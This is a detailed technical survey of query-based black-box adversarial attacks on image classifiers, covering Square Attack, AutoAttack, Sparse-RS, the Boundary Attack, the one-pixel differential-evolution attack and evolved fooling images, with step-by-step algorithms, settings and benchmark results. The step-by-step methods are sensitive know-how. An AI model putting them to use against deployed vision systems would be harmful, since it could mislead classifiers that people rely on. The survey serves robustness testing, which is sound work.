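The large squares set the broad pattern, and the small ones refine it. A 50-pixel square can take 175 × 175 positions and eight colours, which gives 245,000 possible proposals. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the attack needed a median of only 11 queries on a ResNet-50 and one on VGG-16, where the stripes alone were often enough.

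An ℓ2 limit needs a different update, because enlarging one part of the perturbation leaves less length for the rest. The ℓ2 version picks two windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed length for a new pattern in the other, so the total length always stays at the limit.

### Why squares, and what the proof covers

A convolutional network's first layer slides small filters across the image, each covering, say, 3×3 pixels. A filter's output can change most when all nine of those pixels change. A 6×6 square of changed pixels contains 16 complete 3×3 positions. Among other arrangements of 36 pixels, a 4×9 rectangle contains 14, a 3×12 rectangle contains 10, and scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, always contains the most complete filter positions. Squares are therefore a sensible guess,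 but the proof covers only the largest possible change in the first layer and doesn't show that they are best for the whole network.

Moving a channel in one direction across the square helps for a similar reason. Gradients of image classifiers are often roughly constant over small regions. Where they are, changes in the same direction add up, so their combined effect grows with the square's area, while changes in random directions largely cancel, so their combined effect grows only with its width. For a square 50 pixels wide, changing every pixel in the same direction has about 50 times the effect of changing them in random directions.

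There is also a convergence result. It requires a smooth loss and proposals that average to zero and have limited size. It also requires that, for every direction $v$, a typical proposal has some component along it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\langle u, v\rangle| \ge \tilde{C}\,\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert_2$$

Here γ is the step size and $\tilde{C}$ is a positive constant. If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ queries, a bound on the smallest expected gradient during the run also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The search therefore approaches a point where the loss is locally flat. The margin may still be positive there, so the theorem does not guarantee an adversarial example.

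The squares in the actual attack do not meet the last condition. If the gradient formed a checkerboard pattern, a square two pixels wide that changes every value in the same direction would cover two light and two dark cells, and the effects would cancel exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the condition for a variant that chooses a direction separately for every value in the square, but even that proof leaves out the perturbation limit and the clipping.

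The variant was also slower in an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images. The target was a ResNet-50, and the ℓ∞ limit was 0.05. Every version below succeeded on all the images that the model had classified correctly.

| Shape of the change | Directions | Start | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
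| Square (proved variant) | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square (final attack) | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square makes the largest difference. The stripes mostly help with easy images, since they more than halve the median number of queries but lower the average by only a fifth. The choice of $p$ matters less, since for every value from 0.0125 to 0.4 the attack succeeded on all the images and averaged fewer than 140 queries.

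### Results on ordinary ImageNet models

The next table compares attacks limited to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the share of correctly classified images on which the attack failed, then the average number of queries when it succeeded. Bandits estimates the gradient from score differences, and SignHunter searches for the gradient's signs.

| Limit | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
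|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| ℓ2, 5 | Bandits | 9.8%, 1,486 | 6.8%, 939 | 10.2%, 511 |
| ℓ2, 5 | SimBA (waves) | 35.5%, 651 | 12.7%, 582 | 7.9%, 452 |
| ℓ2, 5 | Square Attack | 7.1%, 1,100 | 0.7%, 616 | 0.8%, 377 |

On Inception v3 under the ℓ2 limit, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647 on the images where all three ℓ2 attacks succeeded. SimBA's overall average is lower than Square Attack's, at 651 against 1,100, but it leaves out the images on which SimBA failed, which were more than a third of the total.

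An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows changes of almost 13 brightness steps, which produce visible patterns. At 4/255, where the changes are hard to see, Square Attack still failed on only 0.3% of images for the ResNet-50 and 5.4% for Inception v3, but the average number of queries rose to 652 and 1,013, respectively.

Targeted attacks are harder. On Inception v3 with the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack reached the chosen class on every image, using 4,584 queries on average. With the ℓ2 limit of 5, it failed on 33.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while SimBA failed on 25.5% and Bandits on 24.5%. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy on the target class. They suspected that, with 1,000 classes, the strongest competing class keeps changing, so successive changes to the image counteract each other.

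### Models that mask their gradients

Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST models to resist ℓ∞ changes. When other researchers tested these models with ℓ2 changes using PGD, gradient masking made the models look more robust than they were. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several attacks on one such model, giving the gradient-free attacks 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the model's accuracy under each attack.

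| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Bandits | SimBA | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.5, a tester who ran PGD from 100 starting points would have concluded that the model withstood attack on 36.0% of images, when the true figure was at most 2.4%. Avoiding the model's gradients was not enough to beat PGD, since SimBA and SignHunter also avoid them and both did worse than a single PGD run. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which on a 784-pixel image with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 is only 0.09, well within the 0.3 that the model had learned to resist. Square Attack can instead concentrate its changes in a few places.

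Square Attack also exposed weaknesses in two defences that alter how a network's raw outputs behave in training. An MNIST model trained with one of them, logit squeezing, had 70.6% accuracy after one run of PGD and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. One run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries per image, reduced the model's accuracy to 2.6%.

### Its part in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, includes Square Attack as a check on its gradient methods. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and the third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth is one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only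 if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran the set of four attacks on 49 published models that don't use randomness. Square Attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 17 of them, while the better version of PGD did so for 45. Square Attack did best on MNIST, where it matched or beat the other three attacks on all nine models. On a typical robust CIFAR-10 model it was several points weaker than PGD, and a robust ImageNet model kept 46.8% accuracy under Square Attack but 27.7% under PGD.

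Results on two CIFAR-10 models show why the set needs both kinds of attack. On one model, FAB caused no errors beyond those on unmodified images, so accuracy stayed at 79.3%. The two versions of PGD reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four attacks together to 18.5%. On the other model, accuracy was 71.4% under Square Attack and 0.5% under the better version of PGD. Higher accuracy under Square Attack than under PGD is therefore normal and is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

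Randomised models are a particular problem because a bad proposal can look like an improvement by luck. Croce and Hein changed Square Attack to accept a proposal only if it improved the loss on average over 20 passes through the model. To save time, they cut the run to 1,000 proposals, which still takes 20,000 passes per image. On one randomised CIFAR-10 model, this version reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 78.6%, while PGD with averaged gradients reduced it to 48.8%. Some randomised defences are easier to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one that averages the model's outputs over random points around the input. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% under PGD but 0.4% under Square Attack.

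### Learning which changes to propose

The halving schedule was tuned by hand, and AutoAttack uses a different one. AutoAttack starts with $p = 0.8$, so the first squares on a CIFAR-10 image are 29 pixels wide. It halves $p$ at the points set for a 10,000-query run but stops after 5,000 queries, when the squares are still 4 pixels wide.

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaced the schedule with two small neural networks. One sets the size of the next square from the query number and the share of recent proposals that lowered the model's margin. The other sets the colour from the query number and each colour's recent success. Yatsura and colleagues trained the networks with gradients from a single robust CIFAR-10 model, which they had also trained themselves. The finished attack, Meta Square Attack,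 needs only the target model's scores.

Across 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models, it lowered the measured robust accuracy by the following amounts compared with the better of the two hand-made schedules:

| Queries per image | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction, percentage points | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The learned proposals are therefore most useful when queries are scarce. They also worked on models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without further training. The gain was largest in targeted attacks on an ordinary VGG-16 for ImageNet. With 2,500 queries, the share of images that the model classified correctly at first and the attack failed to push into the target class fell from 51.5% to 16.5%.

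The size network shrinks the squares more slowly when many proposals succeed, so the search keeps making broad changes for as long as they work. On one model, the colour network chose black and white each about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling. Most of the improvement came from the size network, and a tester could copy its rule by hand.

### A few pixels, or one patch

Random search suits problems where the tester must choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts by giving $k$ random pixels random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of the changed pixels to their original values, changes the same number of others, and keeps the swap if the loss falls. The number of pixels swapped shrinks during the run, as the squares do in Square Attack.

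CornerSearch, the earlier few-pixel method, needs 401,408 queries on a 224×224 image just to rank the single-pixel changes. A calculation for a linear model with on-or-off inputs shows how Sparse-RS avoids this. It doesn't need the best $k$ changes, only $k$ that are good enough. If any $k$ of the best $m$ changes out of $d$ will do, swapping one at a time takes on average fewer than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

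queries. With $d = 150{,}528$, $k = 50$ and $m = 10{,}000$, that is about 4,500, whereas measuring every input separately would take some 150,000.

Croce and colleagues let each attack change 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, in each of 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of all tested images that the model misclassified after the attack, including those it already got wrong. They allowed CornerSearch 600,000 queries but tested it on only 100 images because it needs so much computation.

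| Attack | Access | Queries | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | Full | – | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | Scores | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Random search beats the gradient attack here because gradients describe small continuous changes, while each pixel is either chosen or not. Random search also won on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ2 changes. With 24 pixels to change, the model misclassified 85.7% of images under Sparse-RS and 68.7% under PGD₀.

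Sparse-RS was also useful against two MNIST classifiers that run a long optimisation for each prediction, which makes their gradients impractical to compute. When allowed to change 12 pixels, earlier attacks had misled these classifiers on at most 31% and 28% of 100 test images, while Sparse-RS misled them on 55% and 51%.

For patches, the search alternates between moving the patch and repainting parts of it. With 10,000 queries and a 20×20 patch, which covers 0.8% of a 224×224 image, the search misled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images and the ResNet-50 on 79.5%. A gradient attack with full access to the models reached 98.3% and 82.2%. In targeted attacks on VGG-16 with 40×40 patches and 50,000 queries, the gap was much wider, with random search succeeding on 72.7% of images and the gradient attack on 99.4%. Gradients are useful again here because the colours inside a patch can vary continuously.

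Croce and colleagues also made universal patches, which push any image towards one chosen class. They scored each proposal on 30 training images and replaced those images every 10,000 queries so that the patch would not fit one batch too closely. After 100,000 queries, 50×50 patches succeeded against VGG-16 on about 71% of unseen images, compared with 3.3% for patches made with PGD on a surrogate ResNet.

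### Transformers and robust models under few-pixel attack

A vision transformer has no sliding filters, so the argument for squares doesn't directly apply to it. In *BRUSLEATTACK*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) tested one with attacks that change only a few pixels. Their method draws one image of random extreme colours at the start, then searches only for which of its pixels to copy into the picture. It records how often removing each pixel made the loss worse and uses this to decide which pixels to leave alone.

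In targeted attacks on ImageNet, Vo and colleagues' method needed 10,000 queries to reduce the transformer's accuracy to the level that two ResNet-50s reached after 4,000. They suggest that the transformer combines information from the whole picture even in its early layers, so a few altered pixels have less influence. When allowed to change 1% of the pixels and make more than 2,000 queries, their attack succeeded against the transformer about ten percentage points more often than Sparse-RS, so the weaker search had made the transformer look more robust than it was.

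They also attacked defended ResNet-50s, using 500 images that the models had classified correctly. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, the following accuracy remained:

| Model | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| With random noise added to each query | 56.8% | 42.6% |

Training against ℓ2 changes gave a lot of protection against few-pixel attacks, while training against ℓ∞ changes gave little. The better search made the most difference on the model with random noise, where the remaining accuracy measured with Sparse-RS was at least 14 points too high.

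### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

If the model returns only a label, most small changes don't change it, so the tester can't tell which ones help. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) solves this by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and moving it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class.

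At each step, the attack first moves the image in a random direction, keeping it at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps the new image only if the label remains wrong.

The attack also uses the labels to set its step sizes. Close up, the boundary between right and wrong answers looks almost flat, so about half of all small sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the moves are too long and the attack shortens them. It adjusts the inward step in the same way, and the run has converged when that step shrinks to almost nothing.

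The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks. On a ResNet-50, their median squared ℓ2 distance was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, though a third larger than that of DeepFool, another gradient method. The search took about 1.2 million queries per image, but far fewer are enough if the tester only wants a change that is hard to see.

Attacks that use only a network's predicted labels can also work against some forms of gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a training method, pushes a network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. FGSM failed completely on the distilled networks that Brendel and colleagues tested, but the Boundary Attack still found misleading images. On MNIST, these images were almost as close to the originals as those found for an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 they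 were about 1.5 times as far away.

The attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels, so its success rate is always 100%. A meaningful success rate counts only the images whose final perturbation is within a stated limit after a stated number of queries.

Later methods need fewer queries. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that the random walk is not guaranteed to converge, and describes a successor, Boundary Attack++, that uses labels near the boundary to estimate the gradient's direction and needs significantly fewer queries. Staying close to the boundary may also waste queries. In tests for *Triangle Attack* (2021), a label-only method based on geometry, the success rate was highest when the attack used no queries to return to the boundary after each step.

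### Signs that a run has stalled

The tester should record the margin loss after every query and the share of recent proposals that the search accepted. If the search ends with a positive margin, the tester should use these records to check whether it was still making progress. Slow progress is normal on hard images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the loss usually falls in many small steps, and that a single square rarely lowers it much.

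- If the loss is still falling when the queries run out, the budget was too small. On one robust CIFAR-10 model in Yatsura and colleagues' tests, Square Attack left 63.5% accuracy with 1,000 queries, 55.1% with 2,500 and 50.8% with 5,000. AutoAttack had already shown that the true figure was no higher than 43.2%.
- If almost every proposal returns exactly the same loss, the scores are probably rounded or stuck near 0 and 1. Square Attack accepts only a strict improvement, so it stays where it started. The tester should use the raw outputs from before the conversion to probabilities, if they are available, or switch to a label-only attack.
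- If the same image gets different scores when queried twice, the model is random and some accepted changes may have been luck. Each comparison then needs an average over several queries.
- If the search rejects nearly everything while the squares are still large, the schedule may be too slow for the budget. A 10,000-query schedule cut off after 500 queries never gets below 18 pixels on a 224×224 image. Rescaling the schedule to the real budget brings in the smaller squares earlier.
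- If SimBA's perturbation has reached the length limit, more queries cannot help, and the tester needs smaller steps or a different attack.
- If the Boundary Attack's inward step has shrunk to almost nothing while the image is still far from the original, the walk may have reached a poor local minimum. Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one image and got two different end points. Those two happened to be about equally close to the original, but a tester can learn this only by starting again from other images.

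## Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Random search works on a single candidate, so a run that reaches a poor local optimum usually stays there. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and combines them to make new ones. Differential evolution (DE) is one of the simplest versions, and its best-known use against neural networks is the one-pixel attack. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) let the search change one pixel to any colour. The search used only the class probabilities that the network returned.

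### How the search works

A candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's column $x$ and row $y$, and its new red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates. Su and colleagues drew positions uniformly and colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. Nearly a third of the colour values therefore fall outside the range from 0 to 255, and clipping turns them fully off or fully on.
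2. Apply each candidate to the original image, query the model and record the fitness. In a targeted attack, the fitness is the probability of the target class, and higher is better. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues used the probability of the true class, and lower was better.
3. For each of the 400 candidates, pick three members of the population at random, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and make a child, $a + 0.5(b - c)$.
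4. Query the child. It replaces its parent, the candidate with the same place in the list, only if it is fitter.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for at most 100 generations. Stop early if the target class passes 50% or, on ImageNet, if the true class falls below 5%.

A full run takes 400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries. Here is how one child might come about on a 32×32 image:

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
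|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 20 | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| b | 15 | 9 | 250 | 40 | 90 |
| c | 8 | 14 | 100 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.5(b − c) | 3.5 | −2.5 | 75 | −45 | 40 |
| Child | 15.5 | 17.5 | 275 | 15 | 70 |
| After rounding down and clipping | 15 | 17 | 255 | 15 | 70 |

Suppose the aim is to lower the probability of "cat", and the parent's pixel gives 0.62. If the child's pixel gives 0.55, the child replaces the parent. If it gives 0.70, the parent stays.

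The differences between candidates set the size of the steps. Early on, the candidates are spread across the image and the steps are long. The steps shrink as the candidates gather around a few promising pixels, so nobody has to choose a schedule, as they do in Square Attack. Each child can replace only one parent, which stops a single good candidate from taking over the population at once. Many versions of DE also use crossover, in which the child copies some of its numbers from its parent, but Su and colleagues left it out.

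Their paper prints the rule as $a + 0.5(b + c)$, with a plus sign where standard DE has a minus. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, print the same plus sign but describe the step in words as a difference, so the plus is probably a misprint. Copying the printed formula would make the search much worse, because the average child would have twice the coordinates of the average candidate. A population centred on the middle of the image would produce children around the corner farthest from the origin.

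Library defaults can also weaken the attack. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for the PyTorch framework, defaults to 10 candidates and 10 steps, which is about 110 queries instead of 40,400. Its code truncates coordinates to whole numbers but leaves colours as fractions, so the tester should round the final colour to a whole brightness level and query the model again.

### What it found on CIFAR-10

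Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The targeted columns give the success rate for one chosen wrong class.

| Network | Kaggle, untargeted | Kaggle, targeted | Original, untargeted | Original, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 3.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 23.2% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 6.0% |

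The higher figures come from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. This version has 300,000 images, including some that are rotated, clipped or blurred and some that already contain bad pixels. Su and colleagues took the network's own prediction as the true label, so they also attacked images that the network had already misclassified. The untargeted figures are therefore fooling rates. With the original test set, they attacked only correctly classified images.

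They also counted untargeted successes differently on the Kaggle images, where they ran nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, and counted a success if any worked. This probably made little difference, because the same method gave 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3% on 300 original images, close to the rates from direct untargeted attacks. They suggest that the rates fell because the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original images. They had also made small changes to the networks, so the images may not explain the whole drop.

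The range from 22.6% to 35.2% is the better measure of robustness because it counts only errors that the attack caused. Su and colleagues say they attacked 500 Kaggle images per network, but no whole number of images out of 500 gives the exact rates they report (68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53%).

Some errors were much easier to cause than others. Changing one pixel often caused an image of a cat to be classified as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. In one extreme case, an image of a dog could be classified as any of the nine other classes, depending on which pixel was changed and to what colour.

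### Large images

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16.04% of images. The sample was just 150 images of 227×227 pixels. The target was AlexNet, an early convolutional network that was only 57.3% accurate before the attack. When the attack succeeded, the wrong class that AlexNet chose had an average probability of 22.9%. The fitness function rewarded any fall in the true class's probability, even if the lost probability was spread over many other classes, so a search on the margin loss might have found more errors.

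In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) repeated the experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images. With 40,000 queries per image, DE changed AlexNet's prediction on 15.4% of the images, close to the original result. With 10,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 11.1% for VGG-16 and 7.1% for Inception v3. These lower rates may be partly due to the smaller query budget.

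### What it costs

Successful attacks took an average of 12,400 evaluations on Network in Network, 16,000 on the all-convolutional network, 20,000 on VGG16 and 25,600 on AlexNet. Trying all eight corner colours of the RGB cube at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. Each query returns the scores of all ten classes, so one sweep covers every target class, whereas Su and colleagues ran DE separately for each target.

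On small images, it therefore makes sense to run the corner sweep first and then use DE, which can also try intermediate colours, only on the images where the sweep fails.

The comparison comes out differently for large images, because a 224×224 image has 401,408 corner candidates, about ten times the full DE budget. Roith and colleagues point out that this number is also a ceiling, since a tester who restricts the search to corner colours and can make that many queries does better by trying every candidate than by using any clever search.

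### Does it beat guessing?

Su and colleagues compared DE with random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images:

| Network | DE | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

The one-pixel paper doesn't make clear how many random changes it tested. It reports that the random attack made 100 attempts per image, but also that random search and differential evolution used 80,000 evaluations each. The second figure doesn't match the paper's differential evolution settings either, since 400 candidates over 100 generations produce only 40,000 children.

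The results suggest that 100 is the correct number of random attempts. If 80,000 random draws all fail on an image, misleading changes probably make up less than 0.004% of the 17 billion possible ones, equivalent to less than 4% of the colours of a single pixel. On VGG16, the success rates of DE and random search differ by 48 percentage points. If random search had made 80,000 attempts, nearly half the images would need to have misleading changes this rare, and DE would still have to find them, typically within about 20,000 evaluations. The gap is easy to explain with 100 attempts, which would usually miss a change that works one time in a thousand. But DE then had up to 400 times as many queries for each target class, so the table provides little evidence about whether evolution helps.

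The tests by Roith and colleagues are fairer because they gave every method the same budget on a given network. The table shows the share of images whose predicted class changed.

| Search | AlexNet | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE | 15.4% | 11.1% | 7.1% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 15.0% | 11.0% | 7.5% |
| Random search with one candidate | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.3% |

Consensus-based optimisation also keeps a population. It moves the candidates towards an average weighted towards the better ones, and adds random noise that shrinks as the candidates come together. The single-candidate search mostly makes small changes, with an occasional very long jump. When it succeeded on VGG-16, it needed 30 queries on average, against 1,555 for DE, but it found fewer than half as many errors as DE. It seems to succeed on the easy images and get stuck on the harder ones.

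So a population clearly helps here. It remains open whether DE also beats the same number of independent random draws, because Roith and colleagues did not include them.

### Three and five pixels

To change several pixels, the tester gives each candidate five numbers per pixel. Su and colleagues report that three-pixel changes raised the untargeted success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5% on the Kaggle images. Five-pixel changes reached 86.3%. A perfect search on the same network and images could not do worse with five pixels than with three, because two of the five can keep their original colours. Either DE searched less effectively over 25 numbers or the comparison mixes two networks. The text lists the all-convolutional network for both tests, but a table caption lists Network in Network for the five-pixel test.

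A plausible reason DE struggles is that it matches pixels by their order in each candidate, which is arbitrary. Five pixels can be listed in 120 different orders that all describe the same picture. DE subtracts the first pixel of one candidate from the first pixel of another, even if they lie at opposite ends of the image and have unrelated effects. Sparse-RS, the random search for few-pixel changes, avoids this because it only swaps some pixels for others.

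In the 2018 paper, Su and colleagues tried to make five-pixel changes harder to see. They added a penalty to the fitness function for the total change in colour, varied the 0.5 in the mutation rule, and tested four kinds of crossover, in which the child could inherit its parent's pixel positions, colours, both or neither. With the best settings, they changed the predicted class on 78.2% of images for the all-convolutional network, 72.3% for Network in Network and 61.3% for VGG16. On ImageNet, the rate for AlexNet was 31.9%, about twice that of the one-pixel attack.

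The changes were much fainter. On the all-convolutional network, each altered pixel changed by an average of 15 brightness steps per channel, compared with 123 in the one-pixel attack, so even the total over five pixels was smaller. Limiting an attack to one pixel therefore does not make it as hard to see as possible, because the result is often one bright dot.

### Why one pixel can be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the sum of thousands of tiny changes, but this cannot explain an attack that changes only one pixel. In the linear model from the start of the report, moving one pixel's three values by 123/255 raises the score by about 0.014, compared with 0.96 for a small change to every value. For the attack to succeed, either the pixel must have far more influence than average or the network must already have been close to misclassifying the image. The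 lower success rates on cleaner images, and the ease of getting cats classified as dogs, suggest that how close the network already was to an error matters a good deal.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced how the altered pixel affects the layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the original and altered images through the network and subtracted one image's outputs from the other's at each convolutional layer. The result, which they call a propagation map, shows where the change has had an effect. In a typical successful attack, the effect began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer, until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last map.

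A pixel's effect can spread through the network without causing an error, though. In one failed attack the effect faded almost completely, but in another it was at least as strong as in the successful example, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52% while the predicted class stayed the same. In a third, the effect was also strong, but the confidence fell by only one percentage point. When Vargas and Su averaged the maps of 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the two averages looked similar, except that the failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image. The maps help explain how one pixel can affect the output of a deep network, but not why only some pixels change the predicted class.

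Vargas and Su's second experiment says more about where the weak points are. They attacked 5,000 images, counting only errors on images that the network had classified correctly. DE succeeded on 33% for the ResNet and 59% for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. They then moved each successful change to a different pixel, keeping the colour values the same:

| Where the change went | LeNet | ResNet |
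|---|---|---|
| One of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are small regions of the image rather than single pixels. This fits how convolutional layers work, since a pixel lies inside nine positions of a 3×3 filter and a neighbour in the same row or column shares six of them. Nam and Kil found vulnerable neighbours far more often on MNIST, but they tried every brightness on all the neighbours in the same row and column, whereas Vargas and Su tried one colour on one neighbour.

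The result also helps explain how DE performs. About a third of a successful pixel's neighbours also work, so short steps around it are worth trying. If neighbouring pixels had nothing in common, combining good candidates would be no better than guessing. But short steps still fail often enough that a search needs several starting points.

### What is known about newer models

Almost all the evidence on one-pixel attacks concerns older convolutional networks. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies from October 2017 to February 2026. DE was the most common search method, and most of the studies relied on small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only four used a wide variety of data, and only two provided complete code. Almost none gave standardised results for vision transformers or for the image-processing parts of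 models that handle both pictures and text. The studies therefore don't show whether such models are more or less vulnerable to one-pixel attacks than the older networks.

One-pixel attacks have success rates of 7% to 15% on ImageNet. Morshed and colleagues therefore overstate the case for large photographs when they write that changing one pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors. Their claim may be closer to the truth for some medical images. In one study in their review, changing a single pixel lowered a pathology model's confidence that a tissue sample showed dividing cells from 0.96 to 0.10, and the reported success rate was 91%. Causing a false alarm on normal tissue was harder.

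Recent work on large images mostly tries to use fewer queries. Morshed and colleagues describe OPA4HR, which estimates the gradient from small score differences and used about 50% fewer queries on three convolutional networks. Another method, RISOPA, ran up to 57 times faster than DE with similar success on CIFAR-10, but it needs partial access to the model. The studies used different data, networks and budgets, so these savings can't be used to rank the methods.

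There is better evidence on current architectures for attacks that may change more pixels. GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, kept high success rates on the vision transformer ViT-Base. The usual test for a fixed number of pixels is now *sparse-AutoAttack*, which combines two versions of a gradient attack with Sparse-RS and doesn't use DE. On an XCiT, a kind of vision transformer, with 50 pixels to change in each ImageNet picture, Sparse-RS failed on 40.3% of the images and the better gradient attack failed on 30.5%, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026).

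The same paper measures how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing one more pixel partway through such an attack. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. The gradient was somewhat more useful for choosing the colour. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, the corner colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

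These measurements led to a hybrid attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, which uses the gradient to propose pixels and colours but accepts a change only if the measured loss improves. On 17 of 18 combinations of model and settings, it came within one percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it, with less than half the maximum computation. A tester with full access would do better to start with this attack than with DE. With score access alone, Sparse-RS is the natural choice for attacks that can change more pixels, and DE remains useful mainly for one-pixel tests on images too large for a corner sweep.

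## Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies over whole images

The one-pixel attack evolves only five numbers per candidate, while a perturbation of a whole 224×224 colour image has 150,528, far too many for a small population to explore one by one. Whether evolution works at this size depends heavily on the encoding, meaning which numbers describe a candidate and how they are converted into pixels.

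### Fooling images evolved from scratch

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) compared two image encodings by evolving pictures that people could not recognise but networks labelled with high confidence. They did not start from photographs, so there was no original image to stay close to. Fitness was just the probability the network assigned to a class.

The algorithm keeps an archive with one champion for each class, the image that has scored highest on that class so far. At each step, it copies a random champion, mutates the copy and queries the network with it. The copy replaces the champion of every class on which it scores higher. One query therefore tests a new image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a mutated copy of the champion for one kind of lizard can become the champion for another.

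The direct encoding lists every pixel value, or 196,608 numbers for a 256×256 colour image. Each number starts with a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The compositional encoding is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and taking the sine of the vertical coordinate produces repeating bands. A single mutation to this network can alter the whole picture in a coordinated way.

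On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. Against AlexNet on ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.6% across the classes after 20,000 generations, though its images for 45 classes passed 99%. The compositional encoding reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

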